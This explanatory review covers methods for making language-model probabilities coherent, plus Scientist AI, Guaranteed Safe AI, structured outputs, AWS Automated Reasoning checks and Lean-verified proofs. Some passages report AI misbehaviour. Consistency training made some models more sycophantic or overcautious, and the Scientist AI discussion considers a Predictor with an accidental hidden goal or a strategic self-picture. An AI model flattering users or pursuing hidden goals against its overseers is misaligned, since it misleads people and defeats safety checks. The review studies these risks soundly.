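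### Reading probabilities inside the model

A model might hold better probabilities internally than the ones it writes. In *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) looked for these better probabilities in Gemma-2-9b's *embeddings*, the long lists of numbers the model computes as it reads a question.

The researchers trained a second network to compress each embedding into ten numbers and rebuild it from them. They also trained the network to produce the embedding of the negated question when the sign of the first number was flipped and the other nine were left alone. The log-odds of an event and its negation differ only in sign, so the first number could come to represent the log-odds, $z$, which gives a probability of $e^z/(1+e^z)$. (The researchers also rescaled $z$ by a fixed factor.) The training used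 neither the correct probabilities nor the ones Gemma had stated.

All the questions were about dice, such as the chance that eight rolls of a ten-sided die add up to more than 15. On 480 new questions, these were the results:

| Source of the probability | Average distance of a pair's sum from one | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma's written answer | 0.137 | 0.093 |
| Written answers rescaled to sum to one | 0.002 | 0.101 |
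| Recovered from the embedding | 0.038 | 0.101 |

The recovered probabilities were more coherent than the written ones, but simple rescaling did at least as well, and neither method improved accuracy. The recovered probabilities of a question and its negation still sum to slightly more or less than one, because the network processes each question's embedding separately and has only learned to give the two opposite values of $z$.

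Zhu and colleagues conclude that the model may lose critical information when it writes a probability down. The accuracy figures don't support this for dice. Asking Gemma about both events in one prompt and letting it reason first improved both accuracy and coherence, so in this case letting the model reason was more useful than reading its embeddings. The embedding method covers only the rule for negations so far. A simpler method, a linear formula fitted to the true probabilities, was almost perfect on the training questions but useless on new ones.

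### Training on the output of probabilistic programs

Another approach uses a formal component during training and then removes it. In *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a short story with questions, then a probabilistic program for that story, much as in the Model Synthesis Architecture. Running the program gives a distribution over the answers from 0 to 100. The researchers used nearly 15,000 such stories, about sports, healthcare and general topics, to train two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, to give the same probabilities to the corresponding number tokens.

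The trained models generalized fairly well. They came closer to the programs' answers on stories with patterns of evidence that did not appear in training, and a model trained only on sports also improved on healthcare. On sports stories that people had judged, the R² between Llama's average answers and people's rose from 0.51 to 0.78, about the same as for the Model Synthesis Architecture's programs. On OpenEstimate, a separate test of estimating real quantities, Llama's average error fell from 29.0 to 23.3. Its calibration improved on every multiple-choice test in the comparison, but its accuracy rose by only one to four percentage points.

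Training on the full distribution worked better than training on its average alone or on answers taken directly from Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much larger model. Surprisingly, Gemini matched the programs less well than the untrained Llama did. But a language model wrote the programs, which are the standard of correctness here, so some of Gemini's "errors" may be reasonable disagreements with a program's assumptions.

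Zhang and colleagues checked that their programs gave answers close to those of earlier published programs, and they list better validation as future work. Their main experiments did not test whether the trained model's answers to related questions obey the rules of probability. A model that imitates thousands of programs lacks their guarantee of coherence, even if each of its answers is close to the right one.

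### The case for training

The main argument for training is that a learned habit of consistency might extend to relations between questions that nobody has written down, and nobody can write down all of them. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that ordinary training can't produce this habit reliably because it scores each answer on its own. When a model changes its answer to suit the user's opinion, each reply may look fine, and the fault is visible only when someone compares them.

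They propose to score groups of answers. If $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ is the usual training score for a model with parameters $\theta$, and $\phi$ is zero when a group of answers is consistent and negative when it is not, training would maximize:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\phi(x_1,\dots,x_n,\,y_1,\dots,y_n)\bigr]$$

Here the $x$'s are related questions, the $y$'s are the model's answers, and $\lambda$ sets the weight on consistency. Another version uses projection to find the nearest distribution of answers that satisfies the constraint, then trains the model toward it.

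Someone still has to supply $\phi$ and the related questions, and Pres and colleagues accept that this may seem only to move the difficulty. They reply that judging whether two answers agree is much easier than producing consistent answers, so language models can do the judging. They also expect that a model could satisfy $\phi$ with empty or overcautious answers, so they keep the ordinary training score in the formula. More troublingly, they cite an experiment by Africa and Mani in which consistency training made specially prepared models more sycophantic, since a model can be consistent by flattering every user.

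Andrews offers a way to choose the relations for probabilities. A list of separate checks can miss incoherence, as the forecaster who always answers 50% shows. If that forecaster is also asked about "A and B" and "A and not B", it gives 50% to each, when the two should add up to its 50% for A. Andrews proposes a penalty equal to the largest guaranteed Dutch-book profit over a whole batch of answers. By de Finetti's theorem, a penalty of zero means that no further test of the same answers could find an incoherence. The penalty can be calculated without knowing outcomes, so developers could generate as many practice questions as they liked.

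The same approach works for choices. If a model buys bundle A when bundle B is cheaper, and later buys B when A is cheaper, no stable preference for more over less can explain both purchases. Andrews describes penalties for such patterns that, under suitable conditions, are zero only when some utility function fits all the choices. These penalties could detect the circular preferences that DeLLMa's fitted utilities hide. Andrews does not claim that any of them is enough on its own, because a coherent model can still have terrible goals.

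The best argument against relying on training is that there is still little evidence that it produces coherence across a wide range of relations. Yuan and colleagues' reconciler handled new questions, but these involved the same three kinds of relation it had trained on. One version trained only on agreement between repeated runs of the same question, and its violations between related questions still fell by 50% to 58%. Some of that drop could be coherence spreading to untrained relations, but much of it may be reduced noise, since averaging ten runs without any training lowered the same violations by 42% to 53%. Chandak and colleagues' result is better evidence of spread, because their training did not target any of the checks.

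### The case for enforcement

Enforced coherence holds for every input within the method's scope. A Bayesian network stays coherent however many questions it answers, and anyone can check whether a projected set of forecasts obeys its constraints. The reconciler's reductions of 82% to 90%, depending on the kind of violation, are averages over a test set, so they don't limit how badly the next pair of answers might conflict. If a bank sets prices from the forecasts, one large contradiction can cost it more than avoiding many small ones saves.

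People can also inspect an enforced answer. If a network gives a surprising result, they can find the table entry that produced it and change that entry. A trained model has no such entry, and although its written reasoning may help, that reasoning may not be what produced the probability.

The strongest reply is that the guarantee is limited in scope. A guarantee over seven questions doesn't cover an eighth, and exact checking soon takes too much computation as questions are added. Inspection also stops at the elicited inputs, so a reader can see that a table contains 0.8 but not why the language model supplied it. In Yuan and colleagues' test, the model's reasoning improved accuracy more than the constraints did.

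Training still needs elicited inputs. Claude wrote the related questions that the reconciler trained on, and a language model wrote the programs behind Zhang and colleagues' training targets. A false relation that recurs in training can affect every later answer and leaves no record of where the error came from, whereas one in a projection damages a single cluster, where someone can find it.

### Scientist AI

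Two proposals for making advanced AI safe depend on similar choices. One is Scientist AI, from LawZero, a nonprofit research organization founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) worry that rewarding a model for the effects of its outputs gives it goals that nobody specified. They want a system that predicts what agents will do without becoming an agent itself.

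The design first separates facts from claims. If a Flat Earth Society page states that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, the training data record only that the society said so. The claim itself is a separate statement, and the system has to estimate its probability. Only direct measurements, computed outputs and proven statements enter the data as facts. The system is meant to treat people's goals and falsehoods as evidence to explain, without imitating them.

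A network called the Predictor then learns to approximate the Bayesian posterior, $P_n(\cdot)=P_0(\cdot\mid D_n)$, where $P_0$ is a prior over possible explanations of the world and $D_n$ is the data. The Predictor can answer directly, or a second network, the Explainer, can propose statements relevant to the question, which the Predictor evaluates before averaging its answer over a sample of them. This resembles a decomposed answer, except that a learned model proposes the parts. (In Potash's tests of current models, decomposed answers were not reliably more accurate than direct ones.) Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate the harm that releasing it could cause, and withholds the answer if the estimate is too high.

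Scientist AI is an example of trained coherence. Training penalizes its Predictor for departing from a coherent posterior, but Bengio and colleagues write that the Predictor "will never exactly represent a consistent probability distribution".

Their central theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would make a specified harm too likely even behind the guardrail. Sort all possible Predictors into bands by their training loss. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous ones in any band before training, when the network's settings are still random. Let $C$ be the largest factor by which training can raise that share within a band. Then at every step of training:

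$$P(\text{dangerous Predictor})\le C\,R$$

The theorem holds because, in whichever band training reaches, the share of dangerous Predictors is at most $C$ times its original value, which was at most $R$. The overall risk is an average over the bands, so it is at most $CR$. With invented numbers, if one Predictor in a billion is dangerous and training raises that share at most a thousandfold, the risk is at most one in a million. If training could raise it a billionfold, the bound would be 1 and would rule nothing out. The theorem doesn't give values for $C$ or $R$, so the safety case depends on the arguments that both are small.

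| What the paper proves, under its stated conditions | What it assumes or argues for informally |
|---|---|
| The bound $C\,R$ | Dangerous Predictors are rare at every level of loss, and training does not concentrate on them |
| The exact posterior does not depend on the effects of deploying the Predictor | The prior is neutral, and nobody has chosen the data to steer the result |
| With enough computation, the Predictor approaches the posterior on observable statements, and unwarranted confidence becomes vanishingly rare | The prior covers a correct model of the world, the data are informative, and the language of facts carries over to subjects with few verified facts |

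The argument that $R$ is small is that the harms in question require many wrong answers that fit together, such as a long series of safety checks that all underestimate the same danger. A random network is very unlikely to produce such a pattern of errors. Training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after deployment, so it does not directly favor such a pattern either.

Training might produce a hidden goal by accident. Bengio and colleagues answer that the Predictor would still need the rare pattern of coordinated errors to act on it. This seems to be the weakest part of the argument, because one simple internal mechanism can cause many errors at once, so a coordinated pattern need not be as unlikely as the same number of separate accidents. Whether $C$ is small depends on whether training tends to find such mechanisms, which is an empirical question.

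Pres and colleagues raise a related concern that consistency training in general, if it puts strong pressure on a model to be consistent across many situations, might lead the model to form a stable picture of itself, which could help it act strategically. Scientist AI's separation of claims from facts is partly a defence against this, since the model is trained to keep statements about the world consistent and to attribute every first-person remark to whoever made it.

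The theorem also measures harm by the posterior's estimates. If the data contain too little information to reveal a hazard, both the ideal Predictor and the guardrail will miss it. Bengio and colleagues exclude such mistakes from their guarantee, along with deliberate misuse and the safety of agents built on the Predictor.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Bengio also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which makes the formal component central. It describes a family of designs with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof can show, for instance, that the chance of a certain harm stays below a stated limit.

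In an invented example, a controller runs an insulin pump. The world model describes how blood sugar responds to insulin and food, and the specification requires the chance of dangerously low blood sugar to stay below one in a million per day. The verifier proves that the controller meets this requirement. If the world model leaves out exercise, which also lowers blood sugar, the proof is still valid but does not cover a patient who goes for a run. The mistranslated mushroom rule had the same kind of error, but here the formalization to check is much larger.

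### Who vouches for the inputs

In Guaranteed Safe AI, people have to vouch for the world model and the specification. The 2024 paper considers several ways to build a world model, including having machine learning propose one for human experts to audit. Experts can audit the model because it is explicit, but they can check the equations in it more easily than they can notice what is missing. A model of a hospital or an economy would also be far larger than a model of a pump. The proof can't show whether the world model is accurate, because it assumes that it is.

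Scientist AI depends heavily on the process that sorts its training data into facts and claims. Bengio and colleagues state what this process must achieve but do not provide a finished algorithm for it. As a safeguard, they would record a source's statement as a claim unless it is a direct measurement, a computed result or a proof, and have the system abstain more often when the data look doubtful. People would still have to choose the prior, define the harms and set the guardrail's threshold. Auditors could read the statements that the Explainer proposes, but Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the Predictor might have beliefs that it can't express in such statements, and auditors would not see those.

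## Evidence from systems in use

Scientist AI and Guaranteed Safe AI are still proposals, but people already use three simpler kinds of wrapper. Language models fill in forms with a fixed structure, a commercial service checks chatbots' answers against company rules, and proof checkers verify AI-written mathematics.

### Structured outputs

The major model providers offer a feature called *structured outputs*, which controls the form of a model's output. A developer supplies a *schema*, which lists the fields an answer must have and the type of value each can hold. OpenAI promises in its developer guide, *Structured outputs*, that responses will always match the schema. Google made a similar promise for its Gemini models in *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* (2025). Anthropic's guide, also titled *Structured outputs*, attributes its guarantee to constrained decoding.

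The promise has exceptions. A model may refuse a request for safety reasons, and its refusal need not fit the schema. An answer that reaches the token limit may be incomplete. If a schema uses an unsupported feature, the developer gets an error instead of an answer. A program can detect these three exceptions, but Anthropic also lists one that produces no warning. If the permitted labels include "Conversation topic 3", the model may change the capitalization and return "Conversation Topic 3", which a program that looks for an exact match will miss.

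Anthropic does not support minimum and maximum values for numbers, so a developer whose wrapper collects probabilities has to list the permitted values or check afterwards that each number is between 0 and 1. OpenAI and Google support such limits. But none of the three companies lists a rule for comparing two fields, so the election forecaster's incoherent probabilities of 0.40 and 0.50 would pass.

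Anthropic puts required fields before optional ones, so a required answer comes before an optional explanation even if the developer listed the explanation first. This order could lower accuracy if the model needs the explanation to work out the answer. However, the grammar does not apply to the model's extended thinking, so the model can still reason freely before it answers, as in the drafts that helped in Reddy and colleagues' experiments.

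The providers do not promise correct values. OpenAI warns that outputs "can still contain mistakes" and that a model may invent values when the input is unrelated to the schema. In one example from OpenAI's guide, a model extracts an event's name, date and participants from a message about a science fair on Friday. If the schema required a full calendar date and did not allow an empty value, the model would have to supply a date that the message does not contain. Google's *Structured outputs* tells developers to validate every value and to prepare for answers that fit the schema but have the wrong meaning.

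Some independent evidence suggests that enforcing the format is useful. The GDELT Project, which analyses news coverage, asked Gemini to divide television news into stories. Its *Using Gemini 2.5's Structured Outputs To Enforce Consistent Stable JSON Output* reports that without enforcement, as many as half of the JSON objects were invalid under some prompts. That figure doesn't measure whether Gemini divided the news correctly.

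### How Automated Reasoning checks work

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a wrapper built around a solver. Its Automated Reasoning checks compare a chatbot's answers with a written policy, such as an airline's refund rules. In An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, researchers at the company describe four steps:

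1. The system splits the policy into passages. A language model translates each passage into variables and logical rules, and the system merges variables that seem to mean the same thing.
2. People can review the rules, either in logical notation or in English sentences built from templates. They can also write test questions or have a solver generate test cases.
3. When the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the exchange into premises and claims. By default, all three translations must agree.
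4. A solver checks whether the claims follow from the premises and the rules.

To help with the review, the service links each rule to the policy sentences that support it, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*. AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) demonstrates another kind of review with a mortgage policy. The service generates situations that the rules allow, and a person marks whether each one could really happen.

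The solver's result leads to one of these verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning | What AWS advises |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The claim follows from the premises and rules | Send the answer |
| Invalid | The claim contradicts them | Block or rewrite the answer |
| Satisfiable | The claim could be true or false | Add the missing conditions or ask the user |
| Impossible | The premises contradict the rules, or the rules contradict each other | Check the question and the policy |
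| Translation ambiguous | The translations disagree | Clarify the variables or the question |

The system has two other verdicts, one for text that matches none of the variables and one for text too complex to process. It tests for "impossible" before "valid" because any claim follows from contradictory premises.

An and colleagues give an example in which a senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough to visit a park in the low season. The chatbot says no. With the usual 40% discount, a $10 processing fee and tax, the visit costs $35.75. But under the policy, visitors can also buy discounted credits, which lower the discount to 25% but bring the total to about $35.34. Two Claude models wrongly accepted the chatbot's answer, while the solver found the cheaper way to pay.

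The system returned "satisfiable" because the translation left open whether the visitor would use credits. However, the visitor had asked whether it was possible to get in, so the chatbot's "no" was wrong. The system withheld approval, but it should have marked the answer as wrong.

A "valid" verdict covers only the parts of an answer that the policy's variables can express. AWS gives the example of a student who claims they can hand in homework late because they have a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake, the service may mark the claim as valid. It will probably list the fake note as untranslated, but a developer has to check that list.

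### What "99% accuracy" means

AWS advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) and repeated the 99% figure in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). A later AWS post, *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock*, limits the figure to cases where the translation is unambiguous.

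The closest published definition is what An and colleagues call *soundness*:

$$\text{soundness}=1-\frac{\text{wrong answers approved}}{\text{all answers checked}}$$

This is not the same as a solver's soundness, and it rewards caution, since a system that never approved anything would score 100%. The researchers tested the service on 563 answers to questions about policy documents, three times each, and compared it with language models that judged the answers directly:

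| Method | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Wrong answers approved (of 558) | Soundness | Share of approvals that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 94.4% |
| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 92.2% |
| Three language-model judges agree | 366 | 30 | 98.2% | 92.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 97.1% | 92.7% |

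With three translations, the service approved only 15% of the correct answers, and about one in 18 of its approvals was wrong. Its accuracy, in the ordinary sense of the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4%.

Most of the service's lead in soundness over the three judges came from approving fewer answers. If the judges had withdrawn a little over half of their approvals at random, they would have approved as many answers as the service did. About 14 of those would have been wrong, and the judges' soundness would have been 99.2%.

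An and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that a company running a chatbot wants to know what share of all requests end in a wrong approval. A rejected answer can go to a person or back to the model for revision. That is reasonable, but a customer who receives an approved answer cares more about the share of approvals that are right. That share would probably be higher in use than in the test, where a third of the answers were wrong. If 5% of a chatbot's answers were wrong and the service caught them at the same rate as in the test, about one approval in 160 would be wrong.

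However, real mistakes may be harder to catch. The researchers made most of the wrong answers mechanically, for example by removing a condition or reversing a conclusion, and they acknowledge that a chatbot's own mistakes may look different.

On policies from six businesses, the share of answers the service judged valid rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds in which a language model rewrote rejected answers using the solver's feedback. This isn't an independent measure of improvement, because the service also judged the revised answers. Repeated attempts also give a wrong answer more chances to be approved.

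### Rules that miss an exception

Nobody had reviewed the translated rules in the main test. In a separate case study, An and colleagues compared reviewed and unreviewed rules for the airline Ryanair's refunds, using 62 test answers. The reviewed rules approved 20 of the 44 correct answers, up from 11, and none of the 18 wrong answers, down from 2. The review took several hours of work, and the reviewers may have used as many as two-thirds of the tests while doing it. With only 18 wrong answers, the true rate of wrong approvals could be as high as 15%.

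The first translation contained a formal rule that missed its intended meaning. Near the beginning, the policy says that passengers who did not travel get no refund if the flight operated. Exceptions come later in the document. The language model turned the opening sentence into a rule with no exceptions:

$$\text{flight operated}\wedge\neg\,\text{passenger travelled}\rightarrow\neg\,\text{refund}$$

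When a test answer correctly said that a passenger who was denied boarding could get a refund, the service returned "impossible" because the rule granting the refund contradicted another rule. The solver identified both rules.

A missing exception is harder to notice when no other rule conflicts with it. AWS demonstrates this with a policy that grants parental leave after six months' service but has no rule excluding part-time staff. A chatbot says that a part-time employee with eight months' service qualifies, and the verdict is "valid". The translation and the solver's result are both correct, but the approved answer is wrong. A test written for that case exposed the problem.

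AWS now offers a tool that proposes changes to the rules, and a person must accept each change before it takes effect. AWS says a reviewer can "accept with confidence" if the tests that had failed now pass and the others still do. That seems too confident, because the tests cover only the mistakes that someone thought to test for. AWS also recommends comparing the rules with the source document again after each change.

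*VERAFI* (2025) proposes giving a financial agent automatically translated rules in its prompt to guide its reasoning, instead of having a solver check the finished answer against them. This may prevent mistakes earlier, but the model can still break the rules.

### AI-written proofs in Lean

Lean is a programming language for mathematics with a checker that verifies every step of a proof. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture about how many additions and multiplications certain formulas need.

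Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) explains the conjecture by comparing two formulas for a square table of numbers. If the rows of a two-by-two table are $a, b$ and $c, d$, its *determinant* is $ad-bc$ and its *permanent* is $ad+bc$. Determinants of large tables are quick to compute, but the best known method for computing the permanent takes an amount of work that keeps doubling as the table grows. VP contains formulas that are easy to compute in this sense, and VNP also contains formulas like the permanent. The theorem states that some formulas in VNP are not in VP.

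*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reported that an internal Claude model found Anthropic's proof and wrote both the 70-page paper and about 73,000 lines of Lean. OpenAI's proof took a different route and has about 440,000 lines, according to *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (新智元, 2026).

The checker verifies that the steps prove the theorem written in Lean. As 新智元 points out, people still have to confirm that this theorem and its definitions match those in the paper. If the Lean definition of VNP included every formula, for example, the theorem would be true but uninteresting, because mathematicians already knew that most formulas take an enormous number of steps to compute.

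Anthropic's theorem covers every *field*, a class of number systems that includes some where 1 + 1 = 0. In those fields, adding and subtracting are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute. A Lean statement that the permanent is hard over every field would therefore be false, and the theorem's proof needs a different hard formula for these fields.

To check the meaning, a mathematician reads the final theorem, follows each definition it uses and compares those definitions with the standard ones. This is far less work than reading 73,000 lines, because the checker has already verified the proof. Faisal reported that Anthropic, when it released its proof, said no human mathematician had checked it, so presumably nobody had made this comparison yet. As a further check, someone could try to prove in Lean that the definitions in the two separate formalizations are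 equivalent.

Tests of AI provers avoid the problem by settling the formal statement first. The Lean project's public leaderboard accepts each new problem only after review, and then verifies solutions automatically. ProofBench, as Epoch AI describes it, gives the model a theorem in ordinary language and a human-vetted Lean version. Mathematicians could do the same for famous conjectures by agreeing on a formal statement before anyone has a proof. For new theorems that a model generates, they would have to check the statement afterwards. They might find errors like the one in the mistranslated theorem from *FormalRx*, which required every position in a list to differ from itself.

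### Who checks the inputs

| System | What the checker covers | Elicited inputs left to check | Who can check them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured outputs | The form of each answer | Every value in every answer | The developer's own code or staff |
| Automated Reasoning checks | Whether translated claims follow from the rules | The rules, and a new translation of every answer | People review the rules, and several language models compare translations |
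| Lean proofs | Every step of the proof | The theorem and its definitions | Mathematicians |

The amount of human work depends on how often new inputs arrive. Mathematicians can check a theorem's definitions once for everyone who uses the theorem. A company can review its rules once per version, but not the translation of every customer's question, so the service relies on agreement between models, and several models may make the same mistake. With structured outputs, every answer brings new values, and many developers may check only the form.

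Evidence about failures in everyday use is scarce. AWS News Feed's *How automated reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock transform generative AI compliance* (2026) lists customers' savings, such as Amazon Logistics cutting its engineering reviews from eight hours to minutes, but time saved does not measure correctness. The extended test set that An and colleagues used is not public, so outsiders cannot repeat their main test exactly. No published figures appear to exist for how often structured outputs contain wrong values in use, or how often AI-written Lean statements of new theorems fail to express the intended meaning.

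A company could estimate how often its system approves wrong answers by having experts judge a random sample of the approved ones. If the experts found no mistakes in 300 answers, the company could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the system's approvals were wrong.
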